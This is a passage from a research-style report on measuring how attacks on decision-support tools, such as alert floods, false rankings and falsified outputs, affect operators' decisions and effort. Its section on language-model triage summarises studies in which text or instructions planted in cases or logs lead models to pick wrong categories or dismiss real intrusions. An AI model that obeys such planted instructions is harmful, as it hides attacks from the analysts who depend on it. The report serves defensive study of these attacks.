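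|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 2% |

Between the first and last rows, the false-positive rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the number of alerts rises from 3 to 102. An attacker can produce the same 99 extra alerts without changing the detector, by adding 99 harmless events that trigger it.

Real attacks can be even rarer than this. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. At that rate, a team that received 50 alerts an hour around the clock would see one from a real attack about every eight days.

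### False rankings

Few teams can read every alert, so many tools rank alerts by score. Suppose a team reads the 60 highest-ranked alerts in each shift, and a real intrusion ranks eighth. If an attacker creates 53 harmless events that score higher, the intrusion drops to 61st and the team doesn't read it.

The analysts read 60 alerts with or without this attack, so it takes no extra time and the only harm is the missed intrusion. A team that read every alert would find the intrusion but spend more time. The same false alerts can therefore cause either a wrong decision or a distraction, depending on when the team stops reading.

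The attacker can also lower the rank of the important case directly, perhaps with only one change. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) showed that text added to a case can make a model choose a particular wrong category, such as "routine" for a critical software vulnerability.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company to measure how analysts' limited reading time affects detection. He counted the attacks each detector found before its false alarms exceeded a daily limit. Signatures found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. At 12 alerts an hour each, 48 analysts would need a full eight-hour shift to read them. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, signatures found only 1% of attacks.

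Better ranking helped a great deal. Canale's best methods combined weak signals about the same person or machine, and gave less weight to rules that often fire. One version calculates the weight as

w = s / (1 + f/10)

where s is the signal's score and f here is the number of times its rule fires in a day. If a rule fires once a day and gives a score of 0.9, the weight is 0.82, enough to raise an alert by itself. If it fires 50 times, the weight is only 0.15, which is not enough.

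This makes sense for ordinary false alarms, but the formula treats deliberate ones the same way. An attacker who repeatedly triggered a rule could lower the weight given to a later, genuine signal from that rule. Patton's team described the same trick in 2001, but in their version the staff learned to ignore the signal.

### A queue of alerts

If a team reads every alert, each false alert adds work and makes the other alerts wait longer. In a simple queueing model, the added delay can be much worse than the added work.

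Suppose a team can clear μ = 60 alerts an hour and receives λ = 50. The mean time from an alert's arrival to its completion is

W = 1 / (μ − λ) = 1/10 hour, or 6 minutes

If an attacker adds eight false alerts an hour, W rises to 30 minutes. The false alerts require only eight minutes of work an hour, but they delay the average alert by 24 minutes. The average number of unfinished alerts, λW, rises from 5 to 29.

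If more than 60 alerts arrive an hour, the backlog grows without limit. At 70, it grows by ten an hour, so an eight-hour flood would leave about 80 extra alerts. If arrivals then returned to 50, the team would need another eight hours to catch up.

The formula assumes that:

- alerts arrive independently at a constant average rate
- handling times vary randomly around a mean of one minute, following an exponential distribution
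- the team works like one person who handles one alert at a time, in order of arrival
- every alert waits until someone handles it

The 30 minutes is also a long-run average. When a team is this close to its limit, the model takes days to reach that average, so a one-night attack would cause a shorter average delay.

Treating the team as one person makes little difference to the pattern. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour for one analyst, so five analysts would clear 60 an hour. Modeling the five analysts separately gives a mean time of about 9 minutes without the attack and 33 minutes with it.

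Priorities make a much bigger difference. Suppose five of the 50 alerts an hour are urgent, and the one-person team always takes these next. If the eight false alerts are all routine, urgent alerts still take about 2 minutes, while routine ones rise from about 6 minutes to 33. Even if all eight are marked urgent, urgent alerts take only slightly longer. To delay a real urgent alert by much, the attacker would have to send many more false urgent ones or get the real one marked as routine. The attacker therefore gains most by combining a flood of false alerts with a false ranking.

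Dropping alerts limits the delay but leaves some alerts without a decision. If 80 alerts arrive each hour, the team has to drop at least 20. If it drops 20 at random, a real attack has a 25% chance of being dropped. The 2026 survey on alert screening uses the term "uninvestigated rate" for the share of alerts that get no decision.

Tedesco and Aickelin tested an automatic limit on a flood recorded at a hacking contest. It reduced 300,741 alerts to 696. At 60 alerts an hour, reading them would take just under 12 hours instead of about 209 days of continuous work. They warned that a simple limit could discard important alerts and even help the attacker hide, so theirs considered which alerts could be part of a larger attack. They measured data volume and computing time, but had no analysts read the remaining alerts.

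### From lost time to wrong decisions

As in the earlier laptop example, a correct decision can come too late. Suppose the intruder needs 20 minutes to copy the files. In the single-person model, the chance that the team finishes with the alert after the files have gone is

P(time > 20 minutes) = e^(−20/W), with W in minutes

This is about 4% when W is 6 minutes and 51% when it is 30.

A busy team can avoid such delays by checking less. To keep up with 70 alerts an hour, it would have to cut its average handling time from 60 seconds to 51. Operators may also stop judging alarms individually. According to research summarised in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), people who lack the information to check an alarm tend to act on all alarms or ignore them all.

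Operators can also learn to disregard alarms, which is part of what people mean by alert fatigue. Axelsson believed that staff would soon learn to ignore alarms if only a small share were true, even if they had time to investigate every one. Experiments outside security offer some support. People who were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on its alarms at roughly those rates. Someone who acted on a quarter of alarms and couldn't tell true ones from false ones would miss three-quarters of the real incidents.

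The 2023 experiment tested how false alarms affect security decisions. Its 51 participants, mostly recruited through computing courses and mailing lists at one university, played junior analysts. They judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two distant cities within a short time. In *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman (2020) had built these alerts from real examples at the university. Of the 50 alerts, 25 were false in one group and 43 in the other.

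| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of true alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Median share of passed-on alarms that were true | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Mean time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| Mean share of correct decisions | 75% | 76% |

The differences in time and in the share of passed-on alarms that were true were statistically significant. The share of true alarms that were passed on averaged 69% with more false alarms and 78% with fewer, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098).

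The fall from 80% to 33% is mostly a result of the lower base rate of true alarms, rather than worse judgement. An analyst who always passes on 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would pass on 20 true and 5 false alarms in the first group, so 80% of the alarms passed on would be true. At the same rates, the analyst would pass on an average of 5.6 true and 8.6 false alarms in the second group, so only 39% would be true. The group averages also suggest that participants facing more false alarms passed on a slightly smaller share of them, about 23% compared with 28%.

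The extra time is better evidence of distraction, because both groups judged the same number of alerts. It suggests that a flood can slow the work on each alert as well as add alerts. This matters most when a team is near capacity. In the queue with 58 arrivals an hour, spending 4% longer on each alert would reduce the team's capacity to below 58 an hour, and the backlog would grow without limit.

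The experiment was too short to show whether people learn to ignore alarms over weeks, and participants got no feedback that could teach them to. The two groups also rated their workload about the same. But an 86% share of false alarms is modest for a real system. In an earlier study by Sawyer and Hancock, people were worse at spotting malicious emails when only 1% of emails were malicious.

A flood of false alarms may also affect decisions after it ends. In an experiment by Dutt and colleagues, one group practised on alerts that were 52% real threats and another on alerts that were 12% real threats. When both groups then judged a new set with 32% real threats, the group that had practised with fewer threats missed more of them and raised more false alarms. The experiment didn't involve an attacker, but it suggests that people need to see enough real threats to recognise them.

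### Triage by language models

Security teams can make flooding harder by using language models to discard false alarms before an analyst sees them. In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90% of the false positives it received. If it removed an attacker's false alarms at the same rate, the attacker would have to trigger 80 for 8 to reach an analyst. An attacker who made the false alarms more convincing would need fewer.

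But the model also dismissed 31% to 44% of the real attacks it was given, and a larger share when the attacker had planted a false innocent explanation in the data. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found a similar weakness when they planted instructions in logs.

Other studies differ on how well language-model triage works without such manipulation. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recognised nearly all false positives in two datasets and still identified most true threats. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs for language-model agents on 1,247 alerts. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that came from attacks.

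The results may differ partly because the GPT-5 test supplied the relevant network data with each alert, while Tsegai's agents had to search for evidence themselves. When their searches found nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if the lack of evidence proved that nothing had happened. Asking an agent to review its own decision led to more errors. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

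Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which separate agents propose a decision, challenge it and judge the result. It missed only 3.1% of attack alerts, but it passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. Most of that extra work was useful, since about 95% of the alerts it passed on were real.

The sample was easy to classify, though, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who knew this could have caught 98% of the attack alerts, with no false alarms, by escalating only the alerts from those two rules. The results may not carry over to rules that fire on both attacks and harmless activity, which an attacker would use to create convincing false alarms.

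### Ordinary fatigue and deliberate flooding

Most evidence of overloaded security teams concerns ordinary false alarms. *CORTEX* (2025) cites reports of false-positive rates near 99% and describes the breach at the US retailer Target as a case where staff overlooked an important signal. Such cases show that an attacker could benefit when staff have too many alerts to review, but they don't show that the attacker caused the excess alerts.

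The evidence for deliberate flooding is much weaker. Patton and colleagues showed in 2001 that it was possible but couldn't say whether anyone was already doing it. Tedesco and Aickelin used a deliberate flood, but it came from a contest.

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) named the tactic "informational denial-of-service" and modelled it mathematically. In its example, an attacker makes repeated failed logins to a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor, so that operators busy with login alerts respond too late to the temperature alert. The model includes operators' stress and expertise, but Huang and Zhu tested it in simulations, not on people. The most destructive simulated floods took more resources than they were worth to the attacker.

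A large flood of false alerts, like a large rise in referrals, shows up in the daily total. A small increase is easier to miss at first. If a team normally receives 50 alerts an hour, the count will often vary by seven or more by chance, so eight extra would not stand out. Eight extra every hour would add 192 alerts over a day to an expected total of 1,200. That is far more than the usual daily variation of about 35, though a harmless change, such as new software, could also cause it.

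## Measuring decision quality with and without an attack

To measure how an influence attack affects decisions, researchers can add a third condition to the clean and attacked ones. In this condition, people decide comparable cases with the case file but no tool output.

If Q is the quality of the decisions, such as the share that are correct, two differences describe the result:

attack effect = Q_clean − Q_attacked

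remaining value = Q_attacked − Q_alone

The attack effect is the harm the attack does. The remaining value shows whether operators are still better off with the attacked tool than with no tool. The two add up to the value of the clean tool.

An attack can do harm and still leave the tool worth using. In the benefits office, staff decide 90% of claims correctly alone and 99% with the clean tool. When an attacker falsifies the output for 50 of 1,000 claims, staff decide 95.85% of the 1,000 correctly. The attack effect is therefore 3.15 percentage points, or 31.5 extra expected errors, and the tool's remaining value is 5.85 points over working alone. Switching the tool off would raise expected errors from 41.5 to 100.

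If the average covers only the 50 attacked claims, the remaining value is −54 points, because staff decide 36% of these claims correctly with the false output and 90% without the tool. Over all claims, the tool stops being useful once the attacker falsifies more than about one output in seven.

Jabbour's study of hospital clinicians covered all three conditions, if we treat its biased model as an attack. The remaining value was −11.3 points, so the clinicians would have done better without the tool.

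### What attack success rate leaves out

Attack success rate measures the model's vulnerability. In *JevBreak*, Birur and colleagues tried to force every available wrong answer on 240 examples, for a total of 990 attacks on each of seven models. Among attacks on examples the model had previously answered correctly, success rates ranged from 32% to 99%. The rates differed by about 20 percentage points between models with almost the same accuracy, so the measure reveals a weakness that accuracy does not.

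But no person took part in the test by Birur and colleagues. The text they added to each case could state the wrong answer outright, and an operator who read the case would probably notice. The attack success rate also depends on the set-up. Attacks on one model succeeded 88.2% of the time through an interface that returns only fixed answers and 76.5% of the time through an ordinary chat interface.

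An attack with a higher success rate can cause fewer wrong decisions. Suppose a blunt attack on the benefits tool succeeds 90% of the time, but the staff accept only 20% of its false outputs. A subtle attack succeeds 40% of the time, and the staff accept 80% of its false outputs. If the staff make their usual errors, 10% when they decide alone and 1% when the output is true, they would decide about 25% of claims wrongly under the blunt attack and 33% under the subtle one.

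Some attacks do harm even when their success rate is zero. Li and Yin changed people's decisions by manipulating explanations while leaving every recommendation the same. The success rate also covers only attacked inputs, so it leaves out errors that an attack can cause on later, unattacked cases by destroying trust.

### Setting up the experiment

Random assignment prevents the more careful operators from ending up in one condition. Cases also differ in difficulty, so each case should appear in every condition, but to different people. With 60 cases and three groups, the plan could be:

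| | Cases 1–20 | Cases 21–40 | Cases 41–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Alone | Clean | Attacked |
| Group 2 | Clean | Attacked | Alone |
| Group 3 | Attacked | Alone | Clean |

Nobody sees a case twice, and an unusually hard case affects all three averages equally. The order of the conditions should also vary, since people tire and learn. This plan works less well for attacks on trust, because someone who has just seen false outputs may then doubt the clean ones. For those attacks, each person should stay in one condition, which requires more people.

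Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to record each person's answer before and after they see the output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used such a multi-step procedure. This procedure shows who changed their mind. But the second answer also benefits from a second look at the case, and people may defend an answer they have already given.

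The correct answers have to come from outside the experiment, for example from a biopsy or a full fraud investigation. If an expert panel set them after seeing the tool's output, an operator misled by the tool could count as correct.

Realistic attack rates are harder to arrange. If an attacker falsifies one output in 20 and each person decides 40 cases, each sees only two false outputs. Researchers can plant more and then calculate the quality at the real rate r:

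Q_attacked = r × q_false + (1 − r) × q_true

q_false is the quality of decisions on attacked cases, and q_true is the quality on the rest. This works only if people respond to each output in the same way however common the false ones are. The evidence on trust suggests that they often don't, so running the experiment at two different rates of false outputs is a worthwhile check.

What participants are told about the tool also affects the results. Warning them that some outputs are false leads them to search for fakes, while claiming that the tool is nearly perfect encourages them to accept everything. The safest choice is to tell them what real operators would know, including the tool's accuracy in normal use, and to explain the deception afterwards. Participants should also resemble the operators. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices.

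The analysis has to allow for the fact that decisions by one person, or about one case, tend to be alike. A mixed-effects logistic regression does this:

log odds of a correct decision = condition + person + case

The person and case terms account for differences in people's skill and in case difficulty. The model can also let the attack effect vary by person and case, because some people are easier to mislead and some cases are easier to falsify.

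Treating decisions by the same person or on the same case as independent makes results look far more certain than they are. Suppose 30 people in one condition make 40 decisions each, and two decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,200 decisions then give only as much information about the average as roughly 245 independent decisions would (1,200 / (1 + 39 × 0.1)). Correlation between decisions on the same case would reduce this number further.

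### Error rates, signal detection and costs

The error rate is the simplest measure, but it treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equal. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates an operator's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a general leaning towards one answer. It needs only the hit rate H (the share of malicious alerts that the analyst passes on) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of harmless ones passed on):

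sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the analyst distinguishes the two kinds of alert better. A higher c means the analyst is more reluctant to pass on any alert.

The table compares two imaginary attacks on the security team. One adds reassuring summaries to every alert, and the other scrambles some of the scores.

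| | Clean | Reassuring summaries | Scrambled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 69% | 81% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 7% | 19% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.99 | 1.97 | 1.76 |
| Criterion c | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Error rate if half of alerts are malicious | 16% | 19% | 19% |
| Error rate if 1% of alerts are malicious | 16% | 7% | 19% |

In the clean condition, z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.16) is −0.99, so d′ is 1.99; it would be exactly 2 without rounding. If half the alerts are malicious, the two attacks produce the same error rate for different reasons. The summaries barely change the analysts' ability to tell malicious alerts from benign ones, but make them reluctant to pass alerts on. The scrambled scores reduce that ability.

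If only 1% of alerts are malicious, the reassuring summaries cut the error rate by more than half, even though the analysts now miss almost twice as many real attacks. An experiment that reported only accuracy would call this attack an improvement. Expected loss corrects for this by giving each kind of error its own cost:

expected loss = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

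Suppose 10 of 1,000 alerts are malicious and a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss. If a miss counts as 500 units, the total loss is 958 in the clean condition, 1,619 with the summaries and 1,138 with the scrambled scores. If a miss counts as only 20, the summaries reduce the loss from 190 to 131. The summaries increase the loss only when a miss counts as more than about 59 units, so the ranking of the attacks depends on the weight that researchers give to a miss. They should choose that weight before they see the results.

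Signal detection also suggests another interpretation of the Nottingham mammography study, where the tool's errors led readers to miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms. By a rough calculation from the study's medians, c rose by about 0.7 and d′ fell by about 0.3. Copying the tool would have led to more false alarms, so the readers seem mainly to have become less inclined to suspect cancer.

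The method assumes that the evidence for both kinds of case follows normal curves with the same spread. It fails when someone's hit rate is 0% or 100%, which is common when each person judges only a few cases.

### Changes of mind and appropriate reliance

In a before-and-after design, evaluators can count correct-to-incorrect changes, in which an operator who was right switches to a wrong answer after seeing a false output. These changes are the most direct evidence that an output caused an error, but counting them misses operators who would have corrected their own mistakes if they had not seen the false output.

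Schemmer and colleagues (2023) define appropriate reliance as being able to tell right advice from wrong advice and acting on the difference. They use two measures:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that people keep after wrong advice.

The physicians in Chanda's dermatology study had an RSR of 65%. An ideal operator would score 100% on both measures. Simple agreement with the tool, and the reliance and switch fractions that Lu and colleagues used, don't distinguish good advice from bad.

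RAIR and RSR can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed features, meaning people made better use of correct advice. They also lowered RSR compared with no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6% (95% confidence interval), meaning people gave up more of their own correct answers. This is a bad tradeoff if an attacker is adding wrong advice.

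A combined score can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised its combined score, appropriate reliance, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But it found no sign that explanations helped participants reject wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant.

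RSR doesn't measure an attack effect by itself. The benefits office's clean tool never gives wrong advice, so RSR is undefined without the attack and there is no baseline to compare with. If the staff would have got 45 of the 50 attacked claims right on their own, but switch to the tool's wrong answer on 27 of those 45, they keep the right answer on 18 and RSR is 40%. That figure doesn't count any errors that lost trust in the tool causes on the other 950 claims.

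Raees and Papangelis found no agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance. Researchers who calculate several measures and report the most striking one can make the same attack look serious or harmless, so they should choose their measure in advance.

### Separating reliance from the use of information

An operator can make a sensible choice by following an output that turns out to be false. If a tool is right 95% of the time and nothing about a case looks unusual, following it may be the best available decision. RSR still counts that decision as a failure if the output was false. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision maker who has the same information and knows how reliable each source is.

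The ideal decision maker sees the case, the person's own first answer and the tool's answer, then chooses between the two answers. Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as

γ = P(final answer = tool's answer | tool's answer ≠ person's first answer)

They leave out cases where the two agree, since nobody can tell which one the operator followed. They then define four scores:

- R_0, the baseline, is the better result of always following the tool or always following the person.
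- R, the benchmark, is the ideal decision maker's result.
- R_m is the ideal decision maker's result when restricted to the real operators' reliance level.
- B is the result that the operators actually achieve.

The possible gain from combining person and tool well is Δ = R − R_0. The shortfall from the benchmark has two parts:

reliance loss = (R − R_m) / Δ

discrimination loss = (R_m − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

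Suppose another benefits office has 1,000 claims. Its staff and its tool agree on 600 of them, and are right on 560 of those. They disagree on 200 simple claims, where the tool is right 90% of the time, and on 200 complex ones, where it is right 30% of the time. The only answers are "approve" and "reject", so whenever they disagree, one of them is right. The ideal decision maker follows the tool on the simple claims and the staff on the complex ones. The real staff follow the tool 75% of the time on both kinds of claim.

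Now an attacker makes the tool wrong on 100 more simple claims that both would have got right. The staff behave exactly as before.

| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 720 | 720 |
| Always following the tool | 800 | 700 |
| Benchmark (R) | 880 | 780 |
| Benchmark at the staff's reliance level (R_m) | 840 | 750 |
| Staff with the tool (B) | 780 | 705 |

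The attack effect is 75 correct decisions and the remaining value is −15, so the staff would now do better alone. The reliance loss is 0.5 and the discrimination loss is 0.75 both with and without the attack, so comparing only these losses between conditions would not reveal it. Both losses are shares of Δ, which fell from 80 to 60.

The benchmark fell by 100 correct decisions because the attack made the tool's answers less informative. The attacked tool could still add 60 correct decisions to what the staff achieve alone, but only for someone who knew when to follow it. The benchmark overstates what the staff could achieve with the attacked tool, because the ideal decision maker knows how often it is wrong on simple claims and the staff don't.

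Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments that involved ordinary AI errors, not attacks. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the US law school admission test. They followed the AI more often than the benchmark did, but this caused little loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a similar workplace, telling people to trust the tool less would help little unless they also learned when to distrust it.

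In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants at this that even the benchmark scored barely higher than a strategy of always following the AI. A task like this is a poor basis for an attack experiment, because it rewards people for accepting everything the AI tells them until the attack begins.

The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is different. If each hotel review appears only a few times in the data, the calculation can treat the ideal decision maker as already knowing the answer. Guo and colleagues used this overfitted version as an upper bound and checked their conclusions with a version that grouped similar cases. The size of the discrimination loss is therefore less certain than its direction.

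### Influence in four medical studies

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of measures to four studies in which doctors answered, saw a tool's output and answered again. It reports totals of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the participant counts it lists for the four studies add up to 314.

| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
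|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 | 21 | 7 | 274 |
| Tool's accuracy | 80% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Final answers that matched the tool's | 71% | 79% | 72% | 81% |
| Answers changed after seeing the output | 6% | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Automation bias | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 6.94 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.90 |

The influence index measures how much agreement with the tool rises between the first and final answers, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It helps separate the tool's influence from coincidental agreement. The radiologists reading knee scans agreed with the tool 71% of the time, but mostly because they had already reached the same answer. Their overall index was zero, which is odd because every subgroup in that study had a positive index.

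The two bias measures are odds ratios. The automation bias measure compares how often people abandoned a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. The self-anchoring bias measure compares how often people rejected right advice that would have corrected them with how often they accepted it. Campagner and colleagues see a clear sign of either bias only when its ratio is well above 1.

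That cut-off is too lenient for judging an attack. In the endoscopy study, an automation bias of 0.21 meant that participants gave up a right answer 17% to 19% of the time when the tool was wrong, which is often enough to be useful to an attacker who could choose the cases.

None of the studies involved an attacker. The X-ray tool was a trained model, and the others were simulations with a set accuracy. In the ECG study, a cardiologist wrote the explanations and made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant. This resembles an attack on explanations, but the study had no comparison group that saw only good explanations. Comparing first and final answers measures the value of an imperfect tool, but measuring the effect of an attack would require another condition with manipulated output.

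Campagner and colleagues also adjust appropriate reliance for chance and get slightly negative values overall, which would suggest that the doctors relied on the tools less appropriately than chance would predict. The scoring may partly explain this. When doctor and tool are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the doctor becomes more confident, which is impossible for a radiologist who starts at the top of the confidence scale.

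The confidence intervals also look too narrow. Sub-specialists' agreement with the explained MRI advice has a 95% interval of 66% to 67%. Twelve radiologists reading 60 scans each would produce at most 720 readings, and even if all were independent, the interval would be about seven percentage points wide. Campagner and colleagues caution that they didn't correct for testing many groups and measures, so the differences they found between groups need confirming with new data.

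### Simulated operators

Experiments with professionals are slow and expensive, so researchers sometimes simulate the operator. A simulation can show what would happen if people behaved in a certain way. Researchers can use it to compare thousands of attack schedules, find which assumptions affect the results most, and estimate how many participants a real experiment would need. They can't use it to measure how often people accept a false output, because that rate is an input to the simulation.

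In the timing simulations by Fan and colleagues, for example, the operator and the tool err independently. With error rates of 10% and 20%, both would be wrong on only 2% of cases. Real operators and tools often err on the same cases, as the pathologists' shared mistakes showed, so a person's own judgement may be a weaker safeguard than in the simulation. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that real reliance varies far more between people and settings than their fixed rules allow.

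Researchers can also use a language model in place of an operator by giving it the case file and the tool's output and asking for a decision. This could help them find unclear instructions or choose which false outputs to test on people. But a model doesn't get tired or hurry to finish a shift, and a thousand answers from one model aren't equivalent to answers from a thousand people. It may also fail in ways that people don't, such as by following an instruction that an attacker hid in a log and that a human analyst might never see.

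Li and Yin came closest to properly testing a simulated operator when they tried the explanations designed with their network on new people. A full validation would use people, cases and types of attack that were not used to build the simulation. If the simulation is a language model, the human results it is compared with should also be unpublished, because its training data may include published ones.

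A simulation of staff has to reproduce the difference between the clean and attacked conditions, within a margin that the researchers set beforehand. It can predict most individual decisions correctly and still get this difference wrong. In the original benefits office, real staff accept 90% of true outputs and 60% of false ones. Suppose a simulated member of staff accepts every output. With 5% of outputs false, the simulation would match 88.5% of real staff's choices, but its attack effect would be 5 percentage points instead of 3.15, almost 60% too high.

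## Measuring wasted effort and weighing it against errors

The design with clean, attacked and unaided conditions can also measure distraction if researchers record how much effort each decision took as well as whether it was right. The attack's effect on effort is the difference in effort between the attacked and clean conditions. Time is an obvious but incomplete measure of effort, because operators can waste effort in ways that a timer doesn't capture.

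### Measures of effort

| Measure | What to record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | Minutes from opening a case to deciding it | Work by other people, and extra effort that doesn't slow the operator down |
| Extra tests and searches | Scans, log searches and phone calls beyond those in the clean condition | Time spent thinking or rereading |
| Referrals to colleagues | Cases passed on, and the minutes colleagues spend on them | Informal requests for help |
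| Backlog | Unfinished cases at the end of a shift | Checks that staff skip to keep the queue short |
| Harm to other cases | Errors and delays on cases the attacker left alone | Harm that appears after the study ends |
| Workload questionnaire | Operators' ratings of how demanding the work was | Effort that operators forget or don't notice |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate, sweating and other signs of strain | The cause of the strain |

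A medical scenario from Tag and colleagues shows why one measure of wasted effort isn't enough. An attack makes an imaging tool less certain and causes it to highlight the wrong part of a scan. The doctor spends time on irrelevant tissue, orders unnecessary tests and calls in a colleague. Timing the doctor would capture the extra minutes, but not the laboratory's work or the time the colleague spends away from other patients.

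An experiment should also record working time and elapsed time separately, because they can differ. Suppose the analyst with the suspicious laptop takes ninety minutes to decide, but spends fifty of them on other alerts while waiting for the backup team to call back. The distraction took up at most forty minutes of the analyst's work, but the intruder had ninety minutes to copy files.

The mean time per alert matters too, because the median can miss a large increase in work. If an attack makes 10 of 100 alerts take 90 minutes each instead of 10, the median stays at 10 minutes, but the mean rises from 10 to 18, reflecting about 13 extra hours of work.

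False alerts also delay the genuine alerts in the same queue, so comparing the two kinds within one shift would hide much of the harm. Researchers would need to assign whole shifts or teams to either the clean or the attacked condition.

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and researchers combine the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The score can show that someone kept up the usual pace only by working harder. But it doesn't convert into hours, and people can work longer without reporting a heavier load, as happened in the 2023 experiment on false alarms.

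Physiological signals such as heart rate don't depend on the operator's memory, and a wristband can record them without interrupting the work. But an operator's heart rate may rise because of an attack, a cup of coffee or a walk, so these signals are most useful alongside a log of what the operator was doing.

### Why attacked decisions can look faster

Distraction, as Clouse defined it, concerns correct decisions. But comparing the average time of correct decisions in the clean and attacked conditions can give a badly wrong measure of it, because an attack also changes which decisions are correct.

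| | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2 minutes, correct | 3 minutes, correct |
| Case 2 | 10 minutes, correct | 15 minutes, wrong |
| Mean time, correct decisions | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Mean time, all decisions | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |

The attack slowed both cases, but the mean time for correct decisions fell by half because the slow case dropped out of the average. If T is the time and C is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, the size of this distortion within one condition is

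mean T among correct decisions − mean T among all decisions = Cov(T, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance is negative when slow decisions tend to be wrong. In the attacked condition, it is −3 and half the decisions are correct, so the distortion is −6 minutes. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) derives a similar formula for tests of language models' written reasoning. In those tests, keeping only correct answers introduces no bias when correctness and the measured response don't vary together, or when every answer is correct.

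The distortion can also go the other way. In *Speed and Accuracy of Static Image Discrimination by Rats* (2012), all 12 rats had a longer median response time on correct trials than on wrong ones. This is weak evidence about claims officers, but it shows that slow decisions aren't always the bad ones.

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) summarises the Moonraker study, in which participants tried to attack a network that sometimes gave them deceptive responses. Fewer people completed the task when there was deception, and those who did took significantly longer. A similar problem affects this comparison of times, because it covers only the participants who finished. It understates the delay if the deception mostly stopped slow participants, and overstates it if the deception mostly stopped fast but careless ones.

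Statisticians call this problem truncation by death. In a drug trial, researchers may want to compare patients' quality of life after two years, but some patients have died by then. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, gives an invented example in which a drug raises quality of life by 200 points among patients who would survive with or without it. Yet treated survivors average 700 points and untreated survivors average 750. The treated average is lower because it includes a large group of patients whom the drug kept alive with a low quality of life.

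When researchers measure distraction, a wrong decision takes the place of a death. There are four possible groups of decisions:

- correct in both conditions
- correct only in the clean condition
- correct only in the attacked condition
- wrong in both conditions

Only decisions that would be correct in both conditions have two times that fit Clouse's definition. For these,

distraction = mean of (T_attacked − T_clean)

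This is the counterpart of the survivor average causal effect, which *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (2026) defines for people who would survive under either treatment. But an operator can't decide the same case twice without remembering it. As *A unified framework for bounding causal effects on the always-survivor* (2024) explains for patients, researchers can't directly observe who belongs to this group, so they need further assumptions.

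One can assume that the attack never turns a wrong decision into a correct one, so every decision that is correct under attack would also have been correct in the clean condition. Suppose operators get 900 of 1,000 decisions right in the clean condition and 600 of 1,000 right in the attacked one. About 600 of the 900 correct clean decisions would then also have been correct under attack, but nobody knows which ones.

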